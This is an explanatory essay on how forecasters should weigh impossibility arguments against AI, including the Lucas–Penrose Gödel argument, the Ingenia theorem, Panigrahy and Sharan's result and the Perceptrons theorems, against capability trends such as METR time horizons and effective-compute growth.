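# How much weight forecasters should give impossibility arguments against AI capability trends

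## What an impossibility argument claims and what a trend shows

An impossibility argument about AI is an argument that no machine, or no machine of a stated class, can have some capability, however much effort people spend on it. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have based such arguments on logic, computational complexity, the behaviour of complex systems and the body's role in thought. Many AI forecasters instead use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to measurements of what machines could do in past years and continuing it. The two approaches can give opposite answers about the same event, so anyone estimating its probability has to decide how much weight to give each.

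Publications from autumn 2026 illustrate the difference. On 9 October, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restated the thesis of their 2022 book that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mathematically impossible because human intelligence comes from a complex system that no obtainable model can capture. AGI is roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Six weeks later, the evaluation group METR published new measurements of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them.

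Neither publication directly refutes the other. Landgrebe and Smith call their claim "modal and universal", and they grant that flaws in benchmarks (the standard tests of AI systems) do not prove it. A rising curve does not show that the rise will continue until AGI. To compare the argument with the trend, a forecaster has to examine each part of the argument separately.

### The parts of an impossibility argument

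An impossibility argument has three parts: a formal core, which is a theorem or something that can be checked like one; a bridge premise, which is the claim that the formal core describes real AI systems and real human abilities; and a scope, which is the set of systems and achievements the conclusion covers. A forecaster needs all three to apply the argument to a milestone, meaning a dated and checkable achievement. Even a correct theorem is irrelevant to the milestone if it describes a different kind of system or rules out something the milestone doesn't require.

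Sorting a list by computer is a clear example because nobody disputes the mathematics. Suppose a program can learn the order of the items only by comparing them two at a time. A list of n items can arrive in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the program has to determine which one it has. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. The program therefore needs 2^k ≥ n!, or k ≥ log2(n!), in the worst case. Three items have six possible orders and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so some lists need a third comparison. For a million items, the bound is about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method, comes close to this bound, since it never needs more than about 19 million for such a list.

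Radix sort avoids the bound by sorting without comparisons. Take a million whole numbers, each stored as four blocks of eight binary digits. The program puts each number into one of 256 bins according to its last block, gathers up the bins in order, and repeats the process with the next block, always keeping the order from the previous pass within each bin. After four passes, or four million placements, the list is in order. A placement and a comparison don't take the same amount of time, so the ratio of their counts is not a speed-up, and the method works only on items that have digits or something like them. The theorem still holds, but the bridge premise, that a program which sorts numbers must compare them, is false. The theorem's scope also matters, because the bound concerns the worst case. If the list is already in order, 999,999 comparisons are enough to confirm it.

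Computer scientists state the restriction to comparisons openly, but in harder cases the premise that fails may be one that nobody wrote down. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, divides an impossibility result in physics into the goal it seems to rule out, the physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent them and the framework in which physicists pose the problem. He argues that the theorem establishes a contradiction among these elements and leaves open which of them to give up. In 1967, for example, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time combine with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way, and most work on combining them stopped. By 1974 three groups had combined them non-trivially, in what physicists now call supersymmetry, by using a more general kind of algebra than the theorem assumed. None of their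 original papers mentioned the theorem.

Expert acceptance of an impossibility proof doesn't reliably show that its bridge premise holds. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no deeper theory of "hidden variables" could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected within a few years that the proof assumed its conclusion, yet two physicists still described it as "rather decisive" in 1963, three years before John Bell's criticism appeared. But Dardashti's cases are largely ones in which somebody found a way around the result, and other barriers have held, including those to perpetual motion and faster-than-light communication, which the essay *no go theorems* (2013) mentions. The history is therefore a reason to ask, as the computer scientist Richard Lipton did in *are impossibility proofs possible* (2009), whether a proof's list of permitted moves is complete, but not a reason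 to dismiss impossibility results.

Forecasters express their degree of belief in a claim as a probability, called a credence. A theorem that mathematicians have checked deserves a credence very close to 1. A forecast based on that theorem does not automatically deserve the same credence, because it also depends on a bridge premise about brains or software that usually has no proof.

A mistake about scope is harder to notice when a theorem forbids something close to what people want. Arrow's theorem, from economics, shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) points out that the Forest Service can still have an adequate model for its decisions without meeting the goal that Arrow's theorem excludes. Several results about AI are similar. *Impossibility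 Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of them and concludes that those based on limits of deduction rule out "100%-guarantees" for security. Its table marks others as proved only under special conditions, such as perfect information and infinite speed. Few milestones require a guarantee. Most employers would be satisfied with a system that writes sound software 99 times in 100, even though no general method can certify every program.

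*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI mainly as systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work across many fields. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can model the total behaviour of the brain, but they accept that partial models exist, including language models that handle most syntax correctly. The formal core of their argument cannot settle whether most economically valuable work requires a model of the brain's total behaviour or only many partial models.

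### Four conclusions that are easy to confuse

"Machines cannot do this" can mean at least four things, and Landgrebe and Smith's short paper contains versions of all of them. They say in the discussion that no machine will ever achieve AGI, and in an earlier section that no computer program can reproduce the behaviour of complex systems. Their mathematics concerns systems that learn from data, and their review of benchmarks concerns current language models. The milestone in the table is AGI, as Sarma and colleagues define it, by the end of 2036, and each conclusion in turn is assumed to be certainly true.

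| Conclusion | What could still reach the milestone | Probability for the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| No machine, ever | Nothing | Zero, as for every other date |
| No computer program | A machine that does not run a program, such as one grown from living nerve cells | Close to zero, since no such machine is anywhere near that level |
| No system that learns from data | Software that people write by hand or copy from a detailed scan of a brain | Very low, since recent progress has come overwhelmingly from systems that learn |
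| No system of the current design | Any new design, including one that learns from data | Depends on how soon a new design arrives; possibly little changed |

Over ten years, "no machine, ever" and "no system that learns from data" lead to nearly the same forecast, but the first claim is much harder to establish. A forecaster can therefore set it aside and focus on the second. "No system of the current design" limits a ten-year forecast less, because the design may change. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, only in 2017, and a decade is long enough for another change of that size as well as many small ones. A critic who finds a task that every present model fails has some evidence about present models, but needs a separate argument to show that no system that learns from data could do it.

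### Arguments that prove too much

A forecaster can quickly check a bridge premise with the proves-too-much test, which is to see whether the argument's premises, unchanged, would also rule out something already known to be possible. If they would, at least one of them is false.

The No Free Lunch theorems show that if every possible learning problem is equally likely, all methods of learning from examples perform equally well on average, so none beats guessing. Using them to argue that no machine can be a good general learner would also rule out human learners and spam filters, which both do better than guessing. The theorems are sound, but the argument needs the false premise that real problems are spread uniformly. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the equality disappears once the problems have more structure.

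The human brain is the obvious test case for arguments against AGI because it is a physical object with general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith describe their position as strict materialism, and they say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes (roughly, processes in which one stretch of history need not be representative of the rest) without any preparation. An argument that no physical thing can cope with such processes would therefore wrongly rule out the brain too. Their argument is narrower and applies to mathematical models, and to computers because they run on such models. The example of the brain does not refute this narrower argument, but a defender has to say what separates the brain from a machine and why no engineer could ever build it in.

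### Limits in principle and limits in practice

A limit in principle holds no matter how many resources are available, while a practical limit depends on data, money, energy or known methods, and can move. The phrase "mathematically impossible" suggests a limit in principle, but Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting state of the brain's roughly 10^26 interacting particles. They say they do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable once these were known. They call the problem "in-practice unobtainability" and are confident that it is permanent. Forecasters have to decide whether to share that confidence, and a theorem about what follows from missing information will not help them much.

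For a ten-year forecast, practical limits may well matter more than theoretical ones. A shortage of electricity could delay a milestone that is possible in theory, and a theorem could rule out something that nobody would have attempted this century anyway.

### What a trend takes for granted

Trend extrapolation also has a hidden premise. It assumes that whatever drives the curve will continue, without explaining what that is. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example. In January 2026 the leading model on METR's software tasks had a time horizon of about five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and two doublings turn five hours into 20, so the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. By early March a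 new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked too low to Cotra.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split one likely driver of AI capability, growth in "effective compute", into three factors. Effective compute is the computing power available after allowing for better algorithms. Computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by a little over 11 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Investment growth looks the most likely to hit a limit, because ten years at 2.5-fold a year would multiply today's spending more than nine-thousandfold, taking it past the output of the whole world economy. If investment stopped growing, they estimate, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload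 would still fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. They leave open how much new capability each extra unit of computation adds.

Like an impossibility argument, a trend has a limited scope, and METR's time horizon trend covers mostly tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, although newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

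The choice of curve is also an assumption. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's earlier data with a sigmoid, a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. The sigmoid matched past data best of the three curves tried, and it implied a plateau in the near future, whereas METR's exponential continues to rise. Newsroom America reported that METR's update nine months later found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

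Growth must level off eventually. Genewein and colleagues expect natural frictions to bend any runaway growth into an S-shape, but they say the point at which this starts is unknown for the automation of AI research. Past data are a poor guide to where that point is. On the standard S-curve, the logistic, the percentage shortfall from a pure exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. At one per cent of the ceiling, the curve is one per cent below the exponential, which is too small a gap for any existing measurement to detect. The 12-hour estimate that Cotra cites, for example, had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the early doubling time were four months, the curve would climb from one per cent of its ceiling to half of it in a little over two years.

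An impossibility proof fills this gap only if it puts a number on the limit. The sorting bound does, so an engineer can see that merge sort is within three per cent of it. If a proof shows only that machines must fall short of people somewhere, without specifying a task or level, progress could stop next year, or machines could pass every milestone on a forecaster's list before they reach the limit.

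## Arguments from logic and computational complexity

The best-known attempt to prove that no computer can match the human mind starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. More recent arguments draw on computational complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Critics of both kinds of argument mostly dispute the step from the mathematics to conclusions about minds and AI systems, not the mathematics itself.

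### The Gödel argument of Lucas and Penrose

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a program to check any proof in it. For any such system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers, called the Gödel sentence of F, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G, F could verify that proof with its own arithmetic, and so would also prove that a proof of G exists. That amounts to proving that G is false, so F would contradict itself. Therefore, if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, it cannot prove G, and G is true.

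The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it goes like this:

1. A computer follows fixed rules, so the statements of arithmetic that it would ever assert are the theorems of some formal system F.
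2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence G.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the computer cannot, so the person's mind is not equivalent to that computer.
5. The same reasoning applies to every computer, so no computer is equivalent to a human mind.

Adding G to F as a new axiom doesn't rescue the computer, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

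Penrose concluded that the brain must exploit physical processes that no computer can simulate, which he suggested belong to an undiscovered theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity. His conclusion therefore applies to computer programs but not to all machines, since engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same physics. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026) classifies the argument as a claim that no ordinary computer can compute what people do, and notes that Penrose allows that human thought may be another kind of computation. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still cites both Lucas and Penrose in its case against AGI.

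### Whether people know that they are consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, a year before Lucas's article, that a machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person also has to know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a small textbook system, but the F in this argument has to contain everything about arithmetic that the person could ever prove. Nobody has written such a system down, let alone checked that it is consistent.

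Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes the difficulty worse, because it shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If a person's mathematical reasoning were equivalent to such a system, the person couldn't prove that it was consistent. Anyone who claims that people can prove their own reasoning consistent has therefore assumed that people aren't machines, which is what Lucas set out to show.

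Lucas replied that people give up a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement. But people who correct their mistakes can still be inconsistent, and programmers can write software that withdraws a claim when it detects a contradiction. Feeling certain is also a poor guide to consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction.

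Alan Turing had answered an early version of the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He accepted that any particular machine has limits of this kind, but objected that nobody had proved the human intellect free of them. People often give wrong answers, he wrote, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine gives one. He added that a person can outdo only one machine at a time this way, and another machine may be able to answer the question that defeated the first. In a 1947 lecture, Turing had concluded from the same theorems that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

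Turing's remark about infallibility applies to today's language models. Their outputs include false and contradictory statements, so those outputs are not the theorems of any consistent system. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model producing its own Gödel sentence, along with some falsehoods.

Penrose tried in 1994 to avoid the need to inspect F. He supposed that a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to F, and that the mathematician accepts this and is certain of being sound, meaning that they reach only true conclusions. The mathematician then infers that F is sound, even with the extra axiom "my reasoning is equivalent to F", and accepts the Gödel sentence of this extended system. But the extended system cannot prove that sentence, although it was meant to contain all the mathematician's reasoning. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the supposition that the mathematician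 is equivalent to F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that a reasoner's certainty of being sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. If Chalmers is right, Penrose's argument against machines fails because it depends on that certainty.

Gödel's theorem supports a weaker conclusion. Gödel said in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no person could ever solve. He leaned towards the first possibility, but the theorem does not establish it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that people might well be machines who cannot find out which machine they are.

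The argument also does badly on the proves-too-much test. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence stating that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone except Lucas can see that the sentence is true and say so without contradiction, but nobody would conclude from this that Lucas had an inferior mind.

The bridge premise is the weakest part of the Lucas–Penrose argument, because it assumes that people know they are consistent, which they don't seem to. The formal core, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, is proven. The argument applies to every possible computer program, but its scope is narrow for forecasting purposes because no employer or benchmark requires a system to assert its own Gödel sentence.

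### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, get a rigorous result from a similar construction by replacing the disputed claim about human minds with an explicit assumption. They consider AI systems that may either answer a question or abstain from it, and they define three properties:

- **Accuracy:** the system never gives a wrong answer.
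- **Trust:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate, whether because of a proof, a good record or anything else.
- **Human-level reasoning:** the system has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that reads a program and judges whether it always stops. The proof assumes that A always finishes and gives the same answer each time. It then constructs a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers that the program always stops, the program loops forever. If A answers anything else or abstains, the program stops at once. An accurate A never answers "always stops", because that answer would be false, so the program does stop. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program stops,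 but A can never give that answer.

The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or run forever. It uses a trace, a complete record of the steps by which A reaches a verdict. The new program takes another program and a trace as its input. If the trace is a genuine record of A approving the other program, the new program runs that program on the same input and returns a different output. If the new program were given itself and a genuine trace of A approving it, it would have to return something different from what it returns, so no such trace can exist.

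Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding a route through a network. They also give a version with a time limit. For any number of steps T, they construct a program that doesn't stop within T steps and a proof of this whose length doesn't depend on T. An accurate system that runs for less than about T steps has to abstain. If T is a trillion, a person can solve the problem with a few lines of reasoning, while the system needs roughly a trillion steps. Like the sorting bound, this limit is quantitative, but it applies to a puzzle constructed from the system that has to solve it.

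Allowing some error doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider calibrated systems, whose stated probability that a program stops must be within 25 percentage points of the true probability. For every such system that always finishes, some program provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

The human advantage here comes from being an onlooker, whose answer doesn't affect the program. An onlooker may assume that A is accurate and reason from there. If A reasoned from the same assumption, it would answer that the program stops and so send it into the loop. A person in A's position would do no better. Imagine a device that asks Alice, an accurate and trusted logician, whether it will ever switch itself off. It stays on forever if she says yes and switches off otherwise. Her colleagues can correctly predict that it will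 switch off, but she can't say so without being wrong. By the definition above, Alice is not a human-level reasoner, so Panigrahy and Sharan's definition is a poor stand-in for what most people mean by "human-level". As they say, they are not trying to show that people reason better than machines.

The definition also has the odd consequence that a system could lose its human-level status once people begin to trust it, even if its answers don't change. People have their proof about the program only because they assume that A is accurate. If nobody trusts A, nobody has the proof, and A's silence doesn't count against it.

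The theorem's weakest point as evidence against AGI is its scope. Its formal core is a proof, and the bridge premise holds for any AI system that runs as a program, but the theorem excludes a combination of properties that no milestone requires. Panigrahy and Sharan say that an accurate, trusted system may still solve a vast number of useful problems. Its developers may also train a successor that handles the original puzzle, though the successor will have its own puzzle that it cannot handle. The theorem does not limit the capability of a system that is sometimes wrong, as every human expert is. Related theorems limit what anyone can verify about AI systems. For example, Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case.

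### The Ingenia theorem

People who argue from complexity accept that a computer could do what people do, but claim that getting it to do so would take too much computation. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². If n is 100, n² is 10,000, whereas 2^n, which grows faster than any fixed power, is more than 10^30. The NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe that none of them is tractable, though nobody has proved it.

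Computational hardness of this kind doesn't necessarily give people an advantage over machines. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that human thought faces the "frame problem" of working out which beliefs a new event affects, and this problem is intractable in general. Guerzhoy observes that Fodor never claimed people always solve it exactly. If people rely on approximations, machines might be able to do the same.

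van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, try to rule out approximations as well. They accept that human thought is a form of computation and ask whether an engineer could produce a program that behaves like a person by learning from examples. Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

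- The engineer can draw samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. A situation takes up to n binary digits to describe.
- The engineer has to find a program no longer than a given size K.
- In each situation, some set B_s of the possible behaviours B is appropriate. The program must choose an appropriate behaviour with probability at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), where |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a random choice.
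- The engineer only has to find such a program with probability δ(n).

Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. If two of eight possible behaviours are appropriate, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time. With n at 100 and ε(n) equal to 1/n², the program needs a success rate of only 25.01%.

The proof that even this is intractable uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples that each pair a string of n binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1, is promised that one of two cases holds, and must decide which. In the perfect case, some efficient program of at most size k predicts the single digit correctly every time. In the chance case, no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions,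 even though the two cases are so far apart.

Now suppose that an engineer had a tractable method M for AI-by-Learning. van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give M the samples, treating each string as a "situation" and each single digit as a "behaviour", and set K equal to k.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
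4. If its score is clearly better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so M has a reasonable probability of finding a better-than-chance program on each run, and enough runs make success almost certain. In the chance case, no such program exists. The procedure would therefore solve an intractable problem tractably, which is a contradiction, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

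They conclude from it that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of it, such as language or problem-solving. They argue that building the capacities one at a time wouldn't help, because combining them would be intractable. They call existing systems "decoys" that look human only until somebody tests them rigorously. They also say that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a tractable procedure for producing it.

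The claim about inevitability is of limited use to forecasters, because giving AGI a 60% probability by some date doesn't mean calling it inevitable, and people often find things by methods that don't guarantee success. The remark about testing is also weaker evidence than it looks. The theorem's defenders would expect systems to fail stricter tests, but anyone would expect the same of an unfinished technology that is still improving.

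### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two senses. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in a tractable number of steps. The proof needs the wider meaning because it feeds M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and nobody has shown that these resemble human behaviour. A method could learn very well from human data and fail on those samples. It would then solve the engineer's problem without solving Hirahara's, so there would be no contradiction.

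Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learning method can exploit. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, their sentences mostly follow a grammar, and the scenes they look at have edges, surfaces and objects. The theorem is that, with an arbitrary D, some functions are easy to compute but intractable to learn from examples. Guerzhoy agrees, and notes that computer scientists have known this, at least informally, since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

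He compares the mistake to one about logical formulas. Deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true is NP-hard in general, but it doesn't follow that a particular formula is hard. For example, a computer can quickly decide any formula whose clauses each contain at most two variables. Showing that a given formula is hard requires examining that formula, just as showing that human behaviour is hard to learn requires facts about human behaviour.

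The objection can also be made by showing that the proof proves too much. Nothing in the proof mentions people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network to do it with good accuracy in 2012. Guerzhoy gives the example of learning to tell whether an image is on average brighter or darker than a mid-grey. The proof would rule this out too, although it is easy for images of any size. This example therefore still works if a defender replies that ImageNet is a fixed collection, whereas people cope with situations of unlimited variety.

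van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave the engineer perfect data and a very low bar. Guerzhoy answers that they made the task easier in those ways and possibly much harder in another, by requiring the method to succeed on distributions that no human being would produce. A bound on that harder task is not a bound on the real one.

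Could someone repair the proof? Guerzhoy describes several obstacles:

- **Defining human behaviour.** A proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical description of it, and nobody has one. It might be enough to show that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, but that would be a surprising discovery in its own right.
- **Finding an unlearnable part.** People can carry out procedures whose results are very hard to predict from examples, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. But they usually need pen and paper, and a machine that sees the intermediate steps may find the procedure easy to learn. If the training data include program code for the procedure, the machine can simply run it. If the data leave out the secret key, no learner could succeed, and the failure has no bearing on intelligence.
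- **Inductive bias.** Every learning method favours some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because their design takes advantage of how natural images are built up. A proof would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour well enough.

He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Engineers may never find a suitable inductive bias, but he claims that the theorem doesn't settle whether they will.

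Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. The closest thing to an answer is a point that the original paper had already made, as had van Rooij online, that D isn't completely arbitrary because a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this condition excludes far too little, since it permits distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no person would ever write. In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest's *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* again presented the theorem as an established result and did not discuss the objection.

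Another problem doesn't depend on the meaning of D. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low bar. Yet an ordinary chatbot's reply is appropriate far more often than a random string of characters would be. The bar concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no finite test can show that a system fails it. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't identify the size of situation at which learning becomes infeasible, which could be smaller than everyday life requires or far larger than anyone will ever need.

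The existence of people is also a problem for the argument. Natural processes on Earth produced them, and the theorem's defenders allow the engineer to use any method, which would include imitating those processes. Guerzhoy argues that if producing human-level language is intractable on the usual assumptions, then either NP-hard problems are tractable or human evolution was an exponentially unlikely accident. He finds it easier to doubt the usual assumptions than to believe in the accident. A simpler response is to accept that producing human-level language was never intractable.

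The weakest part of the Ingenia argument is its premise that human behaviour can be treated as an arbitrary distribution. The proof itself appears to be sound for arbitrary distributions, given the standard assumptions. If the premise held, the result would cover every learning method anyone might invent.

### AI mathematics in 2026

In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of connections that links every point in a network with the lowest total weight. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that AI had generated the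 main ideas entirely and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Neither result contradicts Gödel's theorem or the conclusion Lucas drew from it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the hypothesis follows from axioms mathematicians accept, and Gödel's theorem does not limit a machine's ability to find proofs that exist. A computer could outdo every mathematician on every problem anyone has posed and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence.

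Penrose's wider view is easier to challenge. He took the Gödel sentence as a sign that mathematical understanding in general is beyond computation, which suggests that computers should do poorly on problems that call for new ideas. The results of 2026 count against that expectation. A defender can still say that the AI produced the ideas without understanding them. This is coherent, but it implies that a machine can get the results without understanding, so a forecaster interested in the results can ignore understanding.

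The incompatibility of accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning has been just as harmless in practice. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (Dan Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, 2026). An AI that writes proofs, combined with a checker that rejects faulty ones, comes close to being accurate by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, and mathematicians have good reason to trust it. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem therefore applies to the combination, which must fail on a puzzle built from its own code, but physicists don't need an answer to that puzzle.

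Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-hard, but this is a weak reason to doubt that machines can do mathematics. NP-hardness describes the hardest statements of each length, and the statements that interest mathematicians have structure that both people and machines can use. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

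The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a situation in which AI brings most of the benefits of a "yes" answer while cryptographic codes stay unbroken. This is roughly what one would expect from Guerzhoy's objection, because cryptographers design codes to leave no pattern that a learner could exploit, whereas mathematics and human behaviour are full of patterns.

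Whether the Ingenia theorem is consistent with AI's results in mathematics depends on how broadly its defenders read it. In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues applied it to single capacities, including problem-solving and reasoning. A reader who took that as a forecast would have expected AI to remain poor at open-ended problems for decades, and would have been wrong about mathematics within about two years. Defenders can reply that the theorem concerns resemblance to people, and that a machine may solve a problem in a way very unlike a person's. Van Rooij and Guest make a narrower claim in a footnote. They allow that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks" and rule out only human-level performance across all domains.

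On the narrow reading, the theorem is consistent with the mathematical results but provides little support for a forecast. Most paid work consists of tasks that someone has already defined, such as auditing a set of accounts or fixing a fault in a program. A collection of systems that each handled some of these tasks could meet Sarma and colleagues' economic definition of AGI without behaving like a human in every situation.

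## Proven limits of particular kinds of AI model

Forecasters encounter proven limits on particular kinds of AI model more often than arguments based on Gödel or the Ingenia theorem, because these limits concern systems that people already use. Most are ordinary theorems that state which class of system they cover. This makes them easier to check than a claim about every machine, but also easier to avoid, since an engineer only has to build a system outside the class. The time this takes varies widely, and in the oldest example it took 17 years.

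### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about the simplest neural networks. A unit in such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or is the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit with weights w1 and w2 would have to meet four conditions:

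- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b < 0.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w2 + b ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w1 + b ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w1 + w2 + b < 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≥ 0. But w1 + w2 + b is negative, so b must be positive, which contradicts the condition b < 0. Therefore no weights satisfy all the conditions, however much the model is trained.

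Adding a layer allows the network to compute exclusive-or. Unit A outputs 1 if at least one of the two inputs is 1, and unit B outputs 1 only if both are. A final unit then computes exclusive-or by outputting 1 only when A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

The book's main theorems cover larger machines, in which many detectors, each looking at some of the inputs, feed one final unit. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can tell whether an odd number of its n inputs are on only if some detector looks at all n. Exclusive-or is this problem with two inputs. Their proof averages the final unit's total over every reordering of the inputs, which doesn't change the right answer. The averaged total depends only on how many inputs are on, and it is a polynomial in that number whose degree is at most the number of inputs the widest detector looks at. It must change sign n times as the count goes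 from 0 to n, so its degree must be at least n.

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, offered their pessimism about larger networks as an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", not as a theorem, and invited others to test it. Many readers concluded that neural networks were finished. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, replied that the book had shown "something much less", though he granted that it had misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the field. By then a network with an added layer had learned exclusive-or, after 2,232 rounds of training.

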